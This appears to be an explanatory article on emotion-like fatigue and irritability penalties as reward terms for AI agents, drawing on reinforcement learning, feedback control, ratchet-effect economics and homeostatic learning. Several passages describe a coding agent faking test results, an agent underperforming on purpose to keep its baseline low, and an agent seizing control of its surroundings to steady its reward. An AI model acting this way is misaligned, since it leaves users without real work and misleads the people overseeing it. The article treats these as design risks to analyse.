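# Fatigue, irritability and other negative signals as self-correcting rewards for AI agents

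## Reward, expectation and feedback control

Some writers on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) propose giving AI agents internal penalties that work like negative emotions. The penalties grow when an agent does much more or much less of something than usual, and fade as it returns to normal. The penalty for doing too much is modeled on fatigue, and the one for doing too little on irritability. Because each penalty disappears once the agent has responded to it, the system corrects itself, at least in theory.

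Suppose a warehouse packer usually fills about 100 boxes in a shift. One day she fills 140, goes home exhausted and works more slowly the next morning, which brings her back to near 100. Some weeks later a jammed conveyor holds her to 60. She grows irritable, and the irritation drives her to clear the jam and pick up the pace until she is back near 100.

Her usual 100 boxes are the *baseline*, the level of performance that others expect of her. For an artificial packer, a designer would replace the tiredness with a *fatigue signal*, an internal penalty for exceeding the baseline or for sustained effort, and the irritation with an *irritability signal*, an internal penalty for falling short. Subtracting both from the agent's reward for its work creates a *two-sided penalty*. People fit this scheme only loosely, since they also tire on days of ordinary output, and an irritated worker may walk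 out.

The scheme appears to have no single founding text. It combines ideas from different authors, mostly in reinforcement learning, which explains how a numerical reward can shape behaviour, and feedback control, which explains how a system can use a deviation from its target to correct that deviation. The term "error" has a different meaning in each field.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the *Introduction* to their textbook on the subject, give the example of a mobile robot that collects trash. The robot's *state* at each moment is its location, what it can see and how much charge its battery holds. It takes an *action*, such as entering another room or heading for the charger, and then receives a *reward*, which is a single number, such as one point for each piece of trash.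 Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and it learns by changing this policy to get more reward over the long run. Nobody tells the robot which action was right, so it has to work this out from the rewards.

Since actions have delayed effects, the quantity to maximise is a total over time, which researchers call the *return*. Most of them discount it, so that later rewards count for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses the standard form:

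G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, three successive rewards of 10 are worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1.

The *value function*, V(s), is the average return an agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows its policy. The choice with the higher immediate reward can have the lower value. Suppose the robot's battery is nearly flat. If it collects one more piece of trash and then runs out of power, its return is 1. If it spends two steps reaching the charger, with no reward, and then collects one piece in each of the next three steps, its return is 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 = 2.20. Going to the charger therefore has the higher value. Sutton and Barto liken reward to pleasure and pain, and value to a more farsighted judgement of how good a situation is.

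The example also shows that a fatigue signal would be useful only when further output would still earn reward but the designer wants the agent to ease off anyway. An ordinary reward-maximising robot will already rest whenever doing so increases its total reward over time.

An agent does not start out with correct values. It has to estimate them, and the usual tool is the *temporal-difference error*: the gap between what the agent receives and now expects, and what it expected a step earlier. In symbols,

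δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s is the state the agent has just left, s′ the state it has reached, and r the reward on the way. Sutton, who gave the first formal results on such methods in 1988, contrasted them with conventional prediction learning, which works from the error between a prediction and the actual outcome. A temporal-difference learner can start revising before the outcome is known.

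Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* uses a drive home from work as an example. The driver predicts travel time, so elapsed minutes serve as the reward, with no discounting (γ = 1). When leaving the office, the driver expects the trip to take 30 minutes.

- Five minutes later she reaches her car, sees rain and expects another 35 minutes. The error is δ = 5 + 35 − 30 = +10.
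- Fifteen minutes after that she leaves the highway in good time and expects 15 more. The error is δ = 15 + 15 − 35 = −5.

Each error corrects the estimate just before it, by the rule V(s) ← V(s) + αδ, where α is a step size. With α = ½, her estimate for leaving the office rises from 30 minutes to 35, and her estimate for reaching the car in the rain falls from 35 to 32.5. She then gets stuck behind a truck and arrives after 43 minutes. If she waits until she is home to update her estimates, the errors for the whole drive are +10, −5, +5, +3 and 0. They add up to 13, the difference between the 43 minutes the drive took and her first estimate of 30.

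Minutes are undesirable in this example, so a positive error is bad. With ordinary rewards, a positive error is good. If an artificial packer expects to earn 100 points in a shift and earns 140, its temporal-difference error is positive, and learning makes whatever it did more likely. After enough such shifts it expects 140, and the error falls to zero. The scheme differs from standard reinforcement learning because its two-sided penalty penalizes a large surplus instead of treating it as a success.

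In the emotional scheme, "baseline" means a level to stay near, which can be confused with the word's existing use in reinforcement learning. Murphy describes methods that make learning less noisy by comparing the return with a learned estimate, also called a baseline. These methods make an action more likely when its return exceeds the estimate.

*Reward is not the optimization target* argues that in deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a large neural network, reward strengthens or weakens the computations that led to an action, and the trained agent need not care about the reward itself. If that is right, a fatigue signal during training would weaken whatever computations produced the overshoot, but the agent would not necessarily want to avoid fatigue. A designer would have to check whether the agent had learned moderation in general or some narrower habit that happened to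 avoid the penalty in training.

### The thermostat

Feedback control addresses a different problem, which is how to keep something steady. In a room thermostat, the standard example, the room's temperature is the *regulated variable* and the temperature on the dial, say 20 °C, is the *set point*. A *comparator* subtracts the reading from the set point to get the *error*. If the room is at 16 °C, the error is +4 °C and the heating comes on. As the room warms, the error shrinks and so does the need for heating. Engineers call this negative feedback because the *correction* opposes the deviation, not because it is unpleasant. An unpleasant feeling supplies negative feedback only if it leads to behaviour that removes its cause.

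The size of a correction matters as much as its direction. A controller might try to bring a room from 16 °C to 20 °C. If it changes the temperature each hour by half the current error, the room warms to 18, 19 and then 19.5 °C, approaching the target. If it changes the temperature by two and a half times the error, the room jumps to 26 °C, then drops to 11 °C, and the swings keep growing. An agent that responded too strongly to fatigue and irritability could similarly swing between overwork and idleness.

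Many household thermostats control only the heating. When the room is too hot, they switch off the furnace and the room cools on its own. A system that also has an air conditioner can actively heat or cool the room, so it is a closer analogue of a two-sided penalty.

Living bodies regulate themselves in a comparable way, keeping internal conditions such as temperature or water content close to a set point, which biologists call *homeostasis*. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a learning agent that monitors its own internal state, such as its hydration, and earns reward when that state moves back toward the set point. Set points can also change. On one common account, a fever is a temporary rise in the body's temperature set point, so a feverish person can shiver while hot.

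A thermostat's error is the difference between how things are and how they *should* be, while a temporal-difference error is the difference between how things are turning out and how the agent *predicted* they would. The phrase "than expected" in the emotional scheme mixes the two, since an expectation can be a standard that somebody sets or a forecast that the agent makes. If a thermostat's set point simply followed the room's recent temperature, the house could gradually freeze without the thermostat ever registering much of an error. An agent whose baseline was its own running forecast could likewise drift a long way up or down with very little penalty.

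### Why anyone would want a brake

The case for penalising an agent that does too much of a rewarded task rests on the difference between what a designer measures and what a designer wants. A reward function is nearly always a stand-in for the designer's goal, such as points for clean floors, clicks or passed tests. An agent can therefore maximise a misspecified reward and produce an outcome the user did not want, which Murphy calls *reward hacking*. His example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary agent rewarded for making as many paperclips as possible, which converts the whole world into a paperclip factory because nobody specified the constraints.

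Coding agents offer a more current example. Suppose a designer rewards an agent for the number of automated tests that its program passes. The agent can earn the full reward by writing a working program or by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success. The second option often takes less work, but it leaves the user with nothing useful.

A brake on reward helps most when the measure matches the purpose over the ordinary range and diverges from it at the extremes. The factory owner wanted a few thousand paperclips, and the catastrophe comes from pursuing ever more. If reward stopped rising at some sensible number and fell beyond it, the incentive to convert the world into paperclips would disappear or at least weaken. The coding agent is a harder case because limiting its score does not directly prevent it from cheating to reach that score. If a good program normally passes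 95 tests out of 100, an agent that tampers with the tests can make them report exactly 95, which matches the baseline and incurs no penalty.

### The essay "Emotions = Reward Functions"

*Emotions = Reward Functions*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposes that designers base reward functions on human affects, the psychological term it uses for emotions and related feelings. It argues that affects evaluate how good a situation is, prompt action, and determine what a creature learns and comes to value, and that reward functions do the same for artificial agents. The essay therefore suggests that researchers write the human affects as reward functions and test which combinations produce which kinds of human-like behaviour. The hope is to create an intelligence with human-like biases, such as a readiness to learn from social contact, which the essay distinguishes from human-level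 intelligence.

The essay gives examples at three levels of detail. The least detailed is a verbal description of surprise, in which an agent constantly predicts what it will perceive next and is surprised in proportion to how wrong the prediction was. The next is a kind of specification card, which the author drew up with an affective psychologist, for the feeling that someone has failed to return a favour. The most detailed is pseudocode for a developmental window in which an infant learns the concept of another agent, on the grounds that social feelings need such a concept to attach to.

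Part of the motivation is safety. The author argues that an instruction not to kill humans means nothing to a system that has yet to form the concepts "human" and "kill", and that by the time it has formed them, it is likely too late to give the instruction. That worry fits an agent that learns everything from reward better than it fits today's language models, which acquire many concepts from text before their developers train them with reward. The author concedes that such models have "centuries worth of experience" in their training data.

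In the discussion under the essay, one commenter suggests fear of heights as a candidate, and the author asks how the visual system would detect "height". The commenter tentatively suggests combining visual depth with the sense of looking down. Every affect that a designer wants to copy needs a detector of this kind, and for many human feelings nobody knows what it is. Fatigue and irritability look easier in the simplified form that the packer illustrates, because a program can count boxes and compare the count with a threshold, although choosing the threshold is hard.

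*Emotions = Reward Functions* does not contain the two-sided scheme. It sets no performance baseline, and it describes no fatigue penalty for exceeding one or irritability penalty for missing it. Surprise comes closest because it grows with the size of an error in either direction, but it concerns what the agent perceives and does not pull the agent's output back to a normal level. The author does not claim to have shown that any of the essay's ideas work. He or she presents the essay as a conversation starter, says that its formal sketches imitate the function of human behaviour rather than copy the neural machinery, and calls for tests.

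### Three claims that can come apart

The argument from a tired packer to a safer machine involves three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim about people is that emotions such as fatigue and irritability are error signals that return behaviour to a set point. Slime Mold Time Mold's *The Mind in the Wheel*, a series of blog essays, describes the mind in roughly this way, with separate "governors" for fatigue, anger and the rest. Petersen's *Functions, Creatures, Learning, Emotion* offers a related philosophical account of emotions as feedback for learning, though he says he has no empirical results. In *Re SMTM*, a reply to the blog series, Byrnes objects that the series' definition of emotion has almost nothing to do with the word's ordinary meaning. If the critics are right, the scheme loses its biological support, but it could still work in a machine because a cost function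 does not have to resemble anything in a brain.

The engineering claim is that an agent can learn under such penalties and will settle near its baseline. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) surveyed 52 papers on emotion in learning agents, some of which derive emotion from homeostasis. In *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, Tiwari (2025) proposed a homeostatic framework as an alternative to fixed external rewards, which in his view leave agents fragile in open-ended settings. Only training runs with penalties on both sides of a baseline can show whether the engineering claim is true, because success with some other emotion-like signal would not be enough.

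The safety claim is that an agent with these penalties does less harm than one without them. An agent could learn from a two-sided penalty to hold its output at 100 boxes a shift and still damage the goods or falsify the count. Negative states might even increase harm. *ai emotions and aligned behavior* reports that language models behave more rashly in negative emotional states, and that desperation in particular is associated with poorer decisions. The finding does not apply directly to a fatigue signal, which is a number that a designer subtracts from reward and may not produce anything like a language model's desperation. Still, it is a reason not to assume that an agent with something like bad feelings will be more careful.

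## A penalty on both sides of a performance baseline

An agent with a two-sided penalty will settle near its baseline only if its reward is highest there. In its simplest form the scheme is

reward = p − f·max(0, p − b) − i·max(0, b − p)

Here p is the agent's performance, b is the baseline, f is the weight of the fatigue signal and i is the weight of the irritability signal. The term max(0, p − b) equals the surplus when performance is above the baseline and zero otherwise. The term max(0, b − p) equals the shortfall when performance is below the baseline and zero otherwise, so the two penalties never apply at once. Both are *level penalties*, which continue for as long as performance differs from the baseline, unlike a reward for changes in an internal state.

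### Where the reward peaks

Suppose an artificial packer earns one point per box and has a baseline of 100 boxes a shift. With an irritability weight of 1, three different shifts would earn it these rewards:

| Boxes packed | No penalties | f = 0.5 | f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 140 | 140 | 120 | 60 |

Each box past the hundredth earns one point and incurs a penalty of f points, so it changes the reward by 1 − f. The baseline is therefore the best output only if f exceeds 1. With f = 0.5, each extra box adds half a point, and the packer does best to keep going. With f = 2, each extra box loses the packer a point, so it does best to stop at 100. If f is exactly 1, the packer has no reason to prefer 100 boxes to 140 or 1,000.

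The 1 in this condition is the task reward for a box. If the designer later raises it to three points and leaves f at 2, every extra box earns a net point and fatigue no longer discourages extra output. The fatigue weight therefore has to exceed the most that an extra unit of output could earn, which is hard to know in an open-ended task.

The irritability weight has less effect on the best output. Below the baseline, each box adds 1 + i to the reward, which is positive even when i is zero because the packer already earns a point per box. Raising i increases the penalty for a shortfall without moving the peak. It changes the best output only if something else discourages packing. Suppose the energy used for each box reduces the reward by 1.2 points. Without irritability, the packer earns most by doing nothing. With i = 0.5, each box up to the baseline adds 1 + 0.5 − 1.2 = 0.3 points, and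 the best output is 100 again.

A designer might prefer a smooth penalty that is mild for small deviations and steep for large ones:

reward = p − k(p − b)²

The weight k sets the strength of the penalty on both sides. This version has a quirk, which is that its peak is never quite at the baseline. For an agent exactly at the baseline, a tiny surplus adds almost nothing to the squared penalty but still earns the full task reward, so going slightly over always pays. Setting the slope of the reward, 1 − 2k(p − b), to zero gives

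best output = b + 1/(2k)

With a baseline of 10, the best output is 11 when k = 0.5 and 10.1 when k = 5. A designer who wants exactly 10 can set the baseline slightly below 10, or remove the task reward p from the formula so that the agent does best by matching the baseline.

Raising k closes the gap but can make learning unstable. If the agent adjusts its output by α times the slope of the reward at each step, each step multiplies its distance from the best output by 1 − 2αk. With α = 0.1 and k = 0.5, the factor is 0.9 and the agent approaches slowly. With k = 5, the factor is zero and the agent reaches the best output in one step. With k = 12, the factor is −1.4 and the agent overshoots by more each time.

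### When output is uncertain

A packer can choose what to aim for, but jams and luck affect how many boxes it finishes. In the linear version, raising the aim by one box gains 1 + i points if the shift ends below the baseline and loses f − 1 points if it ends above. At the best aim the expected gain and loss are equal:

(1 + i) × P(below) = (f − 1) × P(above)

Since the two probabilities add up to 1, the agent should aim to exceed the baseline with probability

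P(above) = (1 + i)/(f + i)

With f = 2 and i = 1, this probability is 2/3. If the packer's results form a bell curve around its aim with a standard deviation of 10 boxes, it should aim for about 104. Raising i to 4 increases the probability to 5/6 and the aim to about 110. The irritability weight had no effect on the best output when the packer had perfect control, but it pushes output above the baseline when results are uncertain. The designer has to set f to i + 2 to make the packer aim for exactly 100. Operations researchers call this calculation the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide how many newspapers to stock when unsold copies and missed sales cost different amounts.

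Scatter lowers the average reward even when the agent chooses the best aim. With f = 2, i = 1 and a standard deviation of 10, the best average is about 89, compared with 100 under perfect control. Halving the standard deviation raises it to about 94.5. In the quadratic version, the best aim stays at b + 1/(2k), but the agent loses k times the variance on average. With a standard deviation of 2, it loses 2 points when k = 0.5 and 20 points when k = 5.

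An ordinary agent that earns a point per box would be indifferent between a steady 100 boxes and an even chance of 50 or 150. With f = 2 and i = 1, the steady shift earns 100 points, while the gamble earns 0 or 50, an average of 25. The two-sided penalty therefore rewards an agent for making its results more certain. The agent could do this by maintaining the conveyor, or by taking control of anything else that might disturb the count, which is a separate safety question.

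### The other kind of baseline

The other kind of baseline is a learned estimate, and subtracting it makes training less noisy without changing which policy is best. This is common in *policy-gradient* methods. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that these methods adjust the policy directly, usually by approximate gradient ascent on expected return.

Suppose an agent chooses between action A, which earns 101 points, and action B, which earns 99. It currently picks each half the time, and a single adjustable number controls how often it picks A. Under the standard update, that number goes up by 50.5 after A and down by 49.5 after B. The average change is a rise of 0.5, which is correct but hard to see among swings about a hundred times larger. If the learner first subtracts a baseline of 100 from the points earned, the number rises by 0.5 after either action,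 which keeps the same average and removes the noise.

Subtracting a baseline doesn't change how outcomes rank, because it takes the same amount from each one. A shift of 140 boxes still scores 40 points more than a shift of 100. A two-sided penalty with f above 1 reverses that ranking. An agent could have both. The penalty would define its reward, and the learning algorithm would subtract its own baseline from that reward to reduce noise.

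### A baseline that follows performance

A fixed baseline is only as good as the designer's choice of number. A hundred boxes may suit one warehouse and be absurd in the next. One alternative is to let the baseline follow what the agent actually does:

b ← b + η(p − b)

Here η (eta) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the baseline adapts. With η = 0.1, a work shift of 140 boxes raises a baseline of 100 to 104.

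As with a thermostat whose set point follows the room, slow drift can incur little penalty. Suppose the packer's output rises by g boxes every shift. The gap between output and baseline widens until η times the gap equals g. The baseline then rises as fast as the output, and the gap stays at g/η. For growth of one box per shift and η = 0.1, the gap settles at 10 boxes, which with f = 2 produces 20 points of fatigue per shift, whether the packer has reached 200 boxes or 300. Against a fixed baseline of 100, a 300-box shift would produce 400 points. Growth of a tenth of a box per shift would produce only 2 points with the moving baseline. Slow decline also incurs little penalty because the baseline falls with the output.

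Even a sudden jump in output can increase an agent's total reward. If the packer moves permanently from 100 boxes to 140, its fatigue penalties add up to 2 × 40/0.1 = 800 points before the baseline has caught up. The extra 40 boxes per shift offset this within 20 shifts, so an agent that gives enough weight to the future should accept the penalty. A moving baseline therefore discourages rapid changes in output but does little to limit its eventual level.

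A smaller η helps against drift. At η = 0.01, the penalty for growth of one box per shift is 200 points a shift instead of 20. But the penalty also lasts for a long time after a legitimate change, such as a new machine that doubles what a packer can comfortably do.

### Holding back to keep the baseline low

People whose targets depend on their past performance often do less, which economists call the *ratchet effect*. Bhaskar, in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, traces it to discussions of Soviet planning. A factory that met its plan received a higher target for later years, which gave its manager a reason not to do too well. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled a manager who, over many periods, weighs the reward for good performance now against more ambitious targets later.

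Output also reveals what someone can do. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) credits Freixas and colleagues (1985) and Laffont and Tirole (1988) with showing how severely the ratchet effect discourages people from revealing this information in long relationships. For example, a supplier that reveals its low costs may get worse terms from the retailer next time.

An artificial agent with a moving baseline could face the same incentive, depending on whether it can keep up a higher output. Suppose a lucky shift lets the packer fill 140 boxes once, after which it goes back to 100. With η = 0.1, its baseline rises to 104 and then sinks, leaving shortfalls of 4, 3.6, 3.24 and so on, which add up to 40 boxes. For each surplus box, the packer therefore gains one point, loses f points to fatigue immediately and loses i points to irritability later. If it does not discount the future, the surplus boxes are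 worth packing only if f + i is less than 1. With f = 0.5, the packer would pack them under a fixed baseline but should refuse them under a moving one if i exceeds 0.5.

A packer that can sustain 140 boxes has the opposite incentive, because a higher baseline relieves it of fatigue. An agent that learns to maximise each shift's reward separately has neither incentive, because it ignores later baselines.

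The best evidence for how much people hold back comes from a company with a formula much like this one. In *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025) studied the roughly 600 salespeople of CCU, Chile's largest beverage producer. About 65% of their pay depended on performance, and most of that depended on the ratio of sales to a monthly goal. CCU's central sales division set each goal by adding 25% of sales one month earlier, 15% of sales two months earlier, 10% of sales three months earlier and 50% of sales twelve months earlier. The weights add up to 100%, so 100 extra units sold in one month raised later goals by 100 units in total.

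In other parts of the company, supervisors set the goals at their own discretion. Some raised them sharply after good months and others hardly at all. In August 2016 CCU moved these salespeople into the central division and onto the formula, which reduced ratcheting for some and increased it for others. By comparing the changes in their sales, Bojilov and colleagues estimated that reducing a supervisor's ratcheting by one standard deviation increased sales by 19% on average. Going from no ratcheting to some hurt sales about twice as much as going from average to high. They estimated the gain from abolishing ratcheting at 34–39%, but consider this an upper bound because no firm can credibly promise to ignore past sales forever.

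Daily figures show that salespeople slowed down as they neared the month's goal. Sales were 11.8% lower on days when a salesperson had already reached 90–100% of the goal than on days when they were below 80%, and 27% lower once they had passed 120%. An anonymous salesperson said in a union document, "I just meet the goals." The commission scheme may explain part of the slowdown, even without any worry about next month's goal. CCU's commission followed an S-shaped curve and stopped rising at 125% of the goal, so an extra sale late in a very good month earned little. The pay curve does not explain the overall 19% as easily, because it stayed the same before and after the reorganisation.

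Other results are mixed. Bojilov and colleagues cite experiments in which tree planters cut their effort by around 20% when told that their pay rate would depend on their first few days' work. They also cite a laboratory study that found the effect only where market competition was weak. *The Ratchet Effect*, which used nine annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019, warns that earlier statistical tests can detect a ratchet effect that does not exist. It instead tested whether good performance made managers see their later targets as more difficult. Targets rose after good results, but the test did not support a ratchet effect among these managers.

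One remedy is to set the baseline from other workers' performance. In a five-year study of a large travel company, Aranda, Arellano and Dávila concluded that targets based on comparable colleagues work better than targets based only on a person's own past (reported in IESE, 2015). An artificial packer's baseline could likewise track the average of other packers, so that its own surplus would barely affect next month's baseline. This works less well if the other packers are copies of the same agent, because they would all learn the same habits and the average would drift with them.

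### Rewarding agents for beating expectations

Could an agent learn anything useful from rewards that depend on a baseline? Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested this with two baselines at once. They wanted to know why people get used to good things and keep comparing what they have with what they want, given how unhappy both habits make them. Their simulated agents had a reward with three parts:

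reward = w₁·r + w₂·(r − Q) + w₃·(r − ρ)

The first part is the ordinary task reward r. The second compares r with Q, the agent's current estimate of the return its action will bring. The third compares r with an *aspiration level* ρ (rho), which the designer sets. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ lie between 0 and 1, and Dubey and colleagues tried 1,330 combinations to find which ones led the agent to collect the most task reward.

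The agents moved around a grid with walls, where one square held food worth one point. Other squares held poison, worth minus one, or sinkholes that were hard to leave. The agents learned by *Q-learning*, which updates an estimate, Q, for each action in each square and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The table gives the average task reward that the best agent of each type collected over its lifetime.

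| Environment | Task reward only | Expectation only | Aspiration only | Expectation and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, food stays put | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Small grid, agent moved elsewhere after eating | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Small grid, food changes place | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Large grid, agent moved elsewhere after eating | low | low | 103 | 130 |

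The aspiration level helped because it made squares without food unattractive. With an aspiration of 0.95, an agent on an empty square receives −0.95 and lowers its estimate of that square's value. Unvisited squares keep their starting estimate of zero, so the agent goes to look at them. An agent with only the task reward estimates every empty square at zero, visited or not, and wanders until it finds the food by chance.

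In a task that never ends, subtracting the same ρ at every step cannot change which policy is best in the long run, since every policy loses the same amount. It does change how the agent explores while it is still learning. The expectation part also shrinks the value estimates themselves. In one example with four squares, an agent with only the task reward learned to value the food square at 100. An agent with an aspiration level valued it at 5, and one with both an expectation and an aspiration valued it at 1.04. When the food moved, the first agent stayed on the empty square for a long time while its estimate slowly fell, and the other two soon left.

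When the aspiration level was too high, the aspiration-only agent began to avoid food on the large grid, where each meal moved it somewhere else. Dubey and colleagues examined a simpler version in which a meal always returned the agent to its starting point. The agent revisited the squares near the start so often that its estimates for them fell very low, and it then took long detours to delay eating, which would send it back there. Adding the expectation part fixed this, as did lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through the agent's life.

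The best aspiration schedule varied with the task. In a *bandit problem*, an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, that pay out at random. When ten arms had clearly different average payouts, an agent with a gradually rising aspiration earned 4,796 points, one with a fixed aspiration earned 4,649, and one with only the task reward earned 4,384. But a standard algorithm called UCB, which favours arms it has tried too few times to judge, beat all three with 4,876. When the payouts drifted constantly, a fixed aspiration performed worse than none, and the best agent raised its aspiration by 0.005 at each of 5,000 steps, from 1.5 to about 26.5.

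That agent also became steadily less happy, if happiness is the subjective reward from the formula, as Dubey and colleagues assume. They call this notion of happiness very simple. By this measure, the agents that collected the most task reward tended to be moderately unhappy, while the happiest agents often failed at the task, getting high subjective reward from empty squares. When all ten arms gave almost the same reward, comparison made the agents unhappy without earning them extra reward.

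These results support only the irritability half of the two-sided scheme. A low reward pushed the agents to look for something better, but nothing penalised them for collecting too much food, and Dubey and colleagues judged every agent by how much it collected. They also picked the best aspiration level separately for each environment, which gave the comparing agents an advantage they would not have on a task unfamiliar to their designer.

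### Aiming for enough

*Satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's term for seeking a result that is good enough, uses an aspiration level in a different way. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, analyse a rule for bandit problems that values each arm as

share of past tries × (average payout − aspiration)

Suppose the aspiration is 0.6, and the agent has tried arm A 90 times, with an average payout of 0.5, and arm B 10 times, with an average of 0.3. Arm A scores 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.09 and arm B scores 0.1 × (0.3 − 0.6) = −0.03, so the agent tries B next, although B's average payout is lower. If A had averaged 0.7, it would have scored +0.09 and the agent would have stayed with it. The rule therefore makes the agent explore when every arm averages below the aspiration and otherwise stay with a proven option.

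An unreachable aspiration keeps such an agent exploring forever. Shinriki and colleagues simulated bandits with eight arms, each with some probability of giving one point, and set the aspiration at 1, which the agent could meet only by winning every time. The agent's *regret*, the reward it lost by not always using the best arm, kept growing at a constant rate. A version that lowered its aspiration based on the evidence did much better, although the mathematical guarantee for the fixed rule does not apply to it. For the emotional scheme, the result suggests that an agent whose baseline is out of reach may keep switching methods instead of improving at any of them.

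Two related papers extend the approach to harder problems. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) uses a running total of how far rewards fall short of the aspiration. The agent can observe this total directly, whereas ordinary regret depends on knowing the best arm. *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (2024) presents a method for neural networks that puts reaching the aspiration ahead of maximising return. The method adjusts how widely the agent explores according to how close it is to the aspiration. The paper recommends it for tasks such as inventory management, where the priority is keeping supplies above a threshold.

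This kind of threshold sets a minimum but no maximum, so these agents lose nothing by exceeding their aspiration. If a designer sets the aspiration between the payouts of the best and second-best arms, only the best arm meets it, and satisficing turns back into maximising.

### Aiming for exactly the target

*Aspiration-based Q-learning* tries to stop an agent from doing too much, but does not penalize it for a surplus. The agent aims for an average return equal to a target, written ℵ (aleph), so a higher average is a miss just as a lower one is. If one available action is worth 4 and another 10, and the target is 8, the agent picks the higher-valued action two-thirds of the time.

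That is simple for a single choice, but a target for a whole task has to carry over from one step to the next. The developers first tried fixing how far the agent should aim between its worst action (0) and its best (1) at every step. In bandit problems, where an action affects only the immediate reward, a setting of one-half gives a return halfway between the extremes, but in other problems it may not. In one small example with a maximum return of 20, a setting of one-half produced 5 instead of 10, so a designer could not pick the setting that would give a desired return.

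A second method subtracts what the agent has already earned from what it still has to earn. With a target of 10 and no discounting, an agent that has earned 1 needs 9 more. This method can miss the target on average when rewards are random. Suppose the first action leads with equal probability to a reward of 15, which ends the task, or to a reward of 1, with 9 more available. In the first case the agent ends with 15. In the second it collects the remaining 9 and ends with 10. The average is 12.5, above the target, because the agent in the second case still aims for 10 instead of aiming lower to offset the possible 15.

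*Aspiration rescaling* addresses this problem. At each step the agent calculates where its target lies between the lowest and highest returns it could still get, and it keeps the same relative position in the next state. This always keeps the target within reach, and the developers proved that the average return matches the target if the agent's estimates are accurate. Unfortunately, the method needs three estimates for each action: the expected return, a low one and a high one.

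Experimental results were promising for bandits but fell short in more complex settings. With neural networks, rescaling was unstable. Early in training, the estimated returns were too low, so the target looked hard to reach and the agent took the actions that maximise return. Simple subtraction, despite its flaw, was more reliable. A later variant of rescaling trained the low and high estimates separately. In a boat-racing game and a repeated bandit problem, it still lagged behind subtraction after 100,000 training steps but had caught up by a million. It also did poorly at crossing an empty grid.

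Ordinary Q-learning tolerates more estimation error because it only has to rank the actions correctly. If all the estimates are half the true values, a maximising agent still picks the best action, but an agent that aims for a return of 10 will get 20. A two-sided penalty avoids this problem by building the target into the reward, so an ordinary maximising algorithm can learn from it.

The two approaches also treat uncertainty differently. An agent with a target of 10 boxes per shift on average can meet it by packing none on half its shifts and 20 on the others. An agent with a two-sided penalty is penalized on every one of those shifts. The target-seeking agent has less reason to make its results certain, but it won't suit a user who needs about 10 boxes every day.

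*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends this work from learning to planning. Its agent calculates a policy from a model of the environment. The agent can track several measures at once, such as boxes packed and electricity used, and the designer specifies a set of acceptable average totals instead of a single number. The agent then uses further criteria, including safety, to choose among the policies that meet this specification. The designer doesn't have to combine boxes and electricity into one score, as a two-sided penalty would require. However, if the model underestimates how fast the packer works, the agent will overshoot for much the same reason that the learning version did.

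## Rewarding the return to a set point

A two-sided penalty lowers an agent's reward at every step it spends away from its baseline. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning* instead rewards an agent for bringing an internal variable, such as its hydration, closer to a set point and penalizes it for letting the variable move away.

The psychologist Clark Hull proposed in 1943 that animals learn actions that reduce a *drive* such as hunger or thirst. Keramati and Gutkin's *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011) turned his proposal into a reward function that standard learning algorithms can use. Their longer paper, *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014), compares the theory with animal experiments.

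### Reward as a fall in drive

Let H be the agent's internal state and H* its set point. The drive, D(H), is a number that is zero at the set point and grows as the state moves away from it. When an action takes the agent from one state to the next, its *drive-reduction reward* is the amount by which the drive falls:

reward = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

Suppose an animal's set point is 10 units of water and its drive is D(H) = (H − 10)². At 6 units, the drive is 16. Drinking 3 units takes the animal to 9, where the drive is 1, so the reward is 16 − 1 = 15. Drinking another 3 units takes it past the set point to 12, where the drive is 4. The reward is then 1 − 4 = −3, so the designer needs no separate rule against drinking too much.

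This is the formal counterpart of the fatigue signal's penalty for excess, but it applies only once. If the animal stays at 12, its drive stops changing, so its reward is zero. A penalty equal to the drive's current level would instead subtract 4 points at every step.

An animal has many needs, so H is usually a list of numbers, h₁, h₂ and so on, each with its own set point. Keramati and Gutkin combine them into a single drive:

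D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m determine the shape of the drive function. The drive is the straight-line distance from the set point when n = m = 2, and the squared distance used in the water example when n = 2 and m = 1.

### Why maximising this reward minimises deviation

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that earns the most discounted reward also has the lowest discounted total of drive. The proof consists of writing out the rewards along a path and regrouping them:

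total reward = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

= D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The starting drive D₀ is the same whatever the agent does, and 1 − γ is positive, so the agent can increase the total only by reducing the discounted sum of drive in the last bracket.

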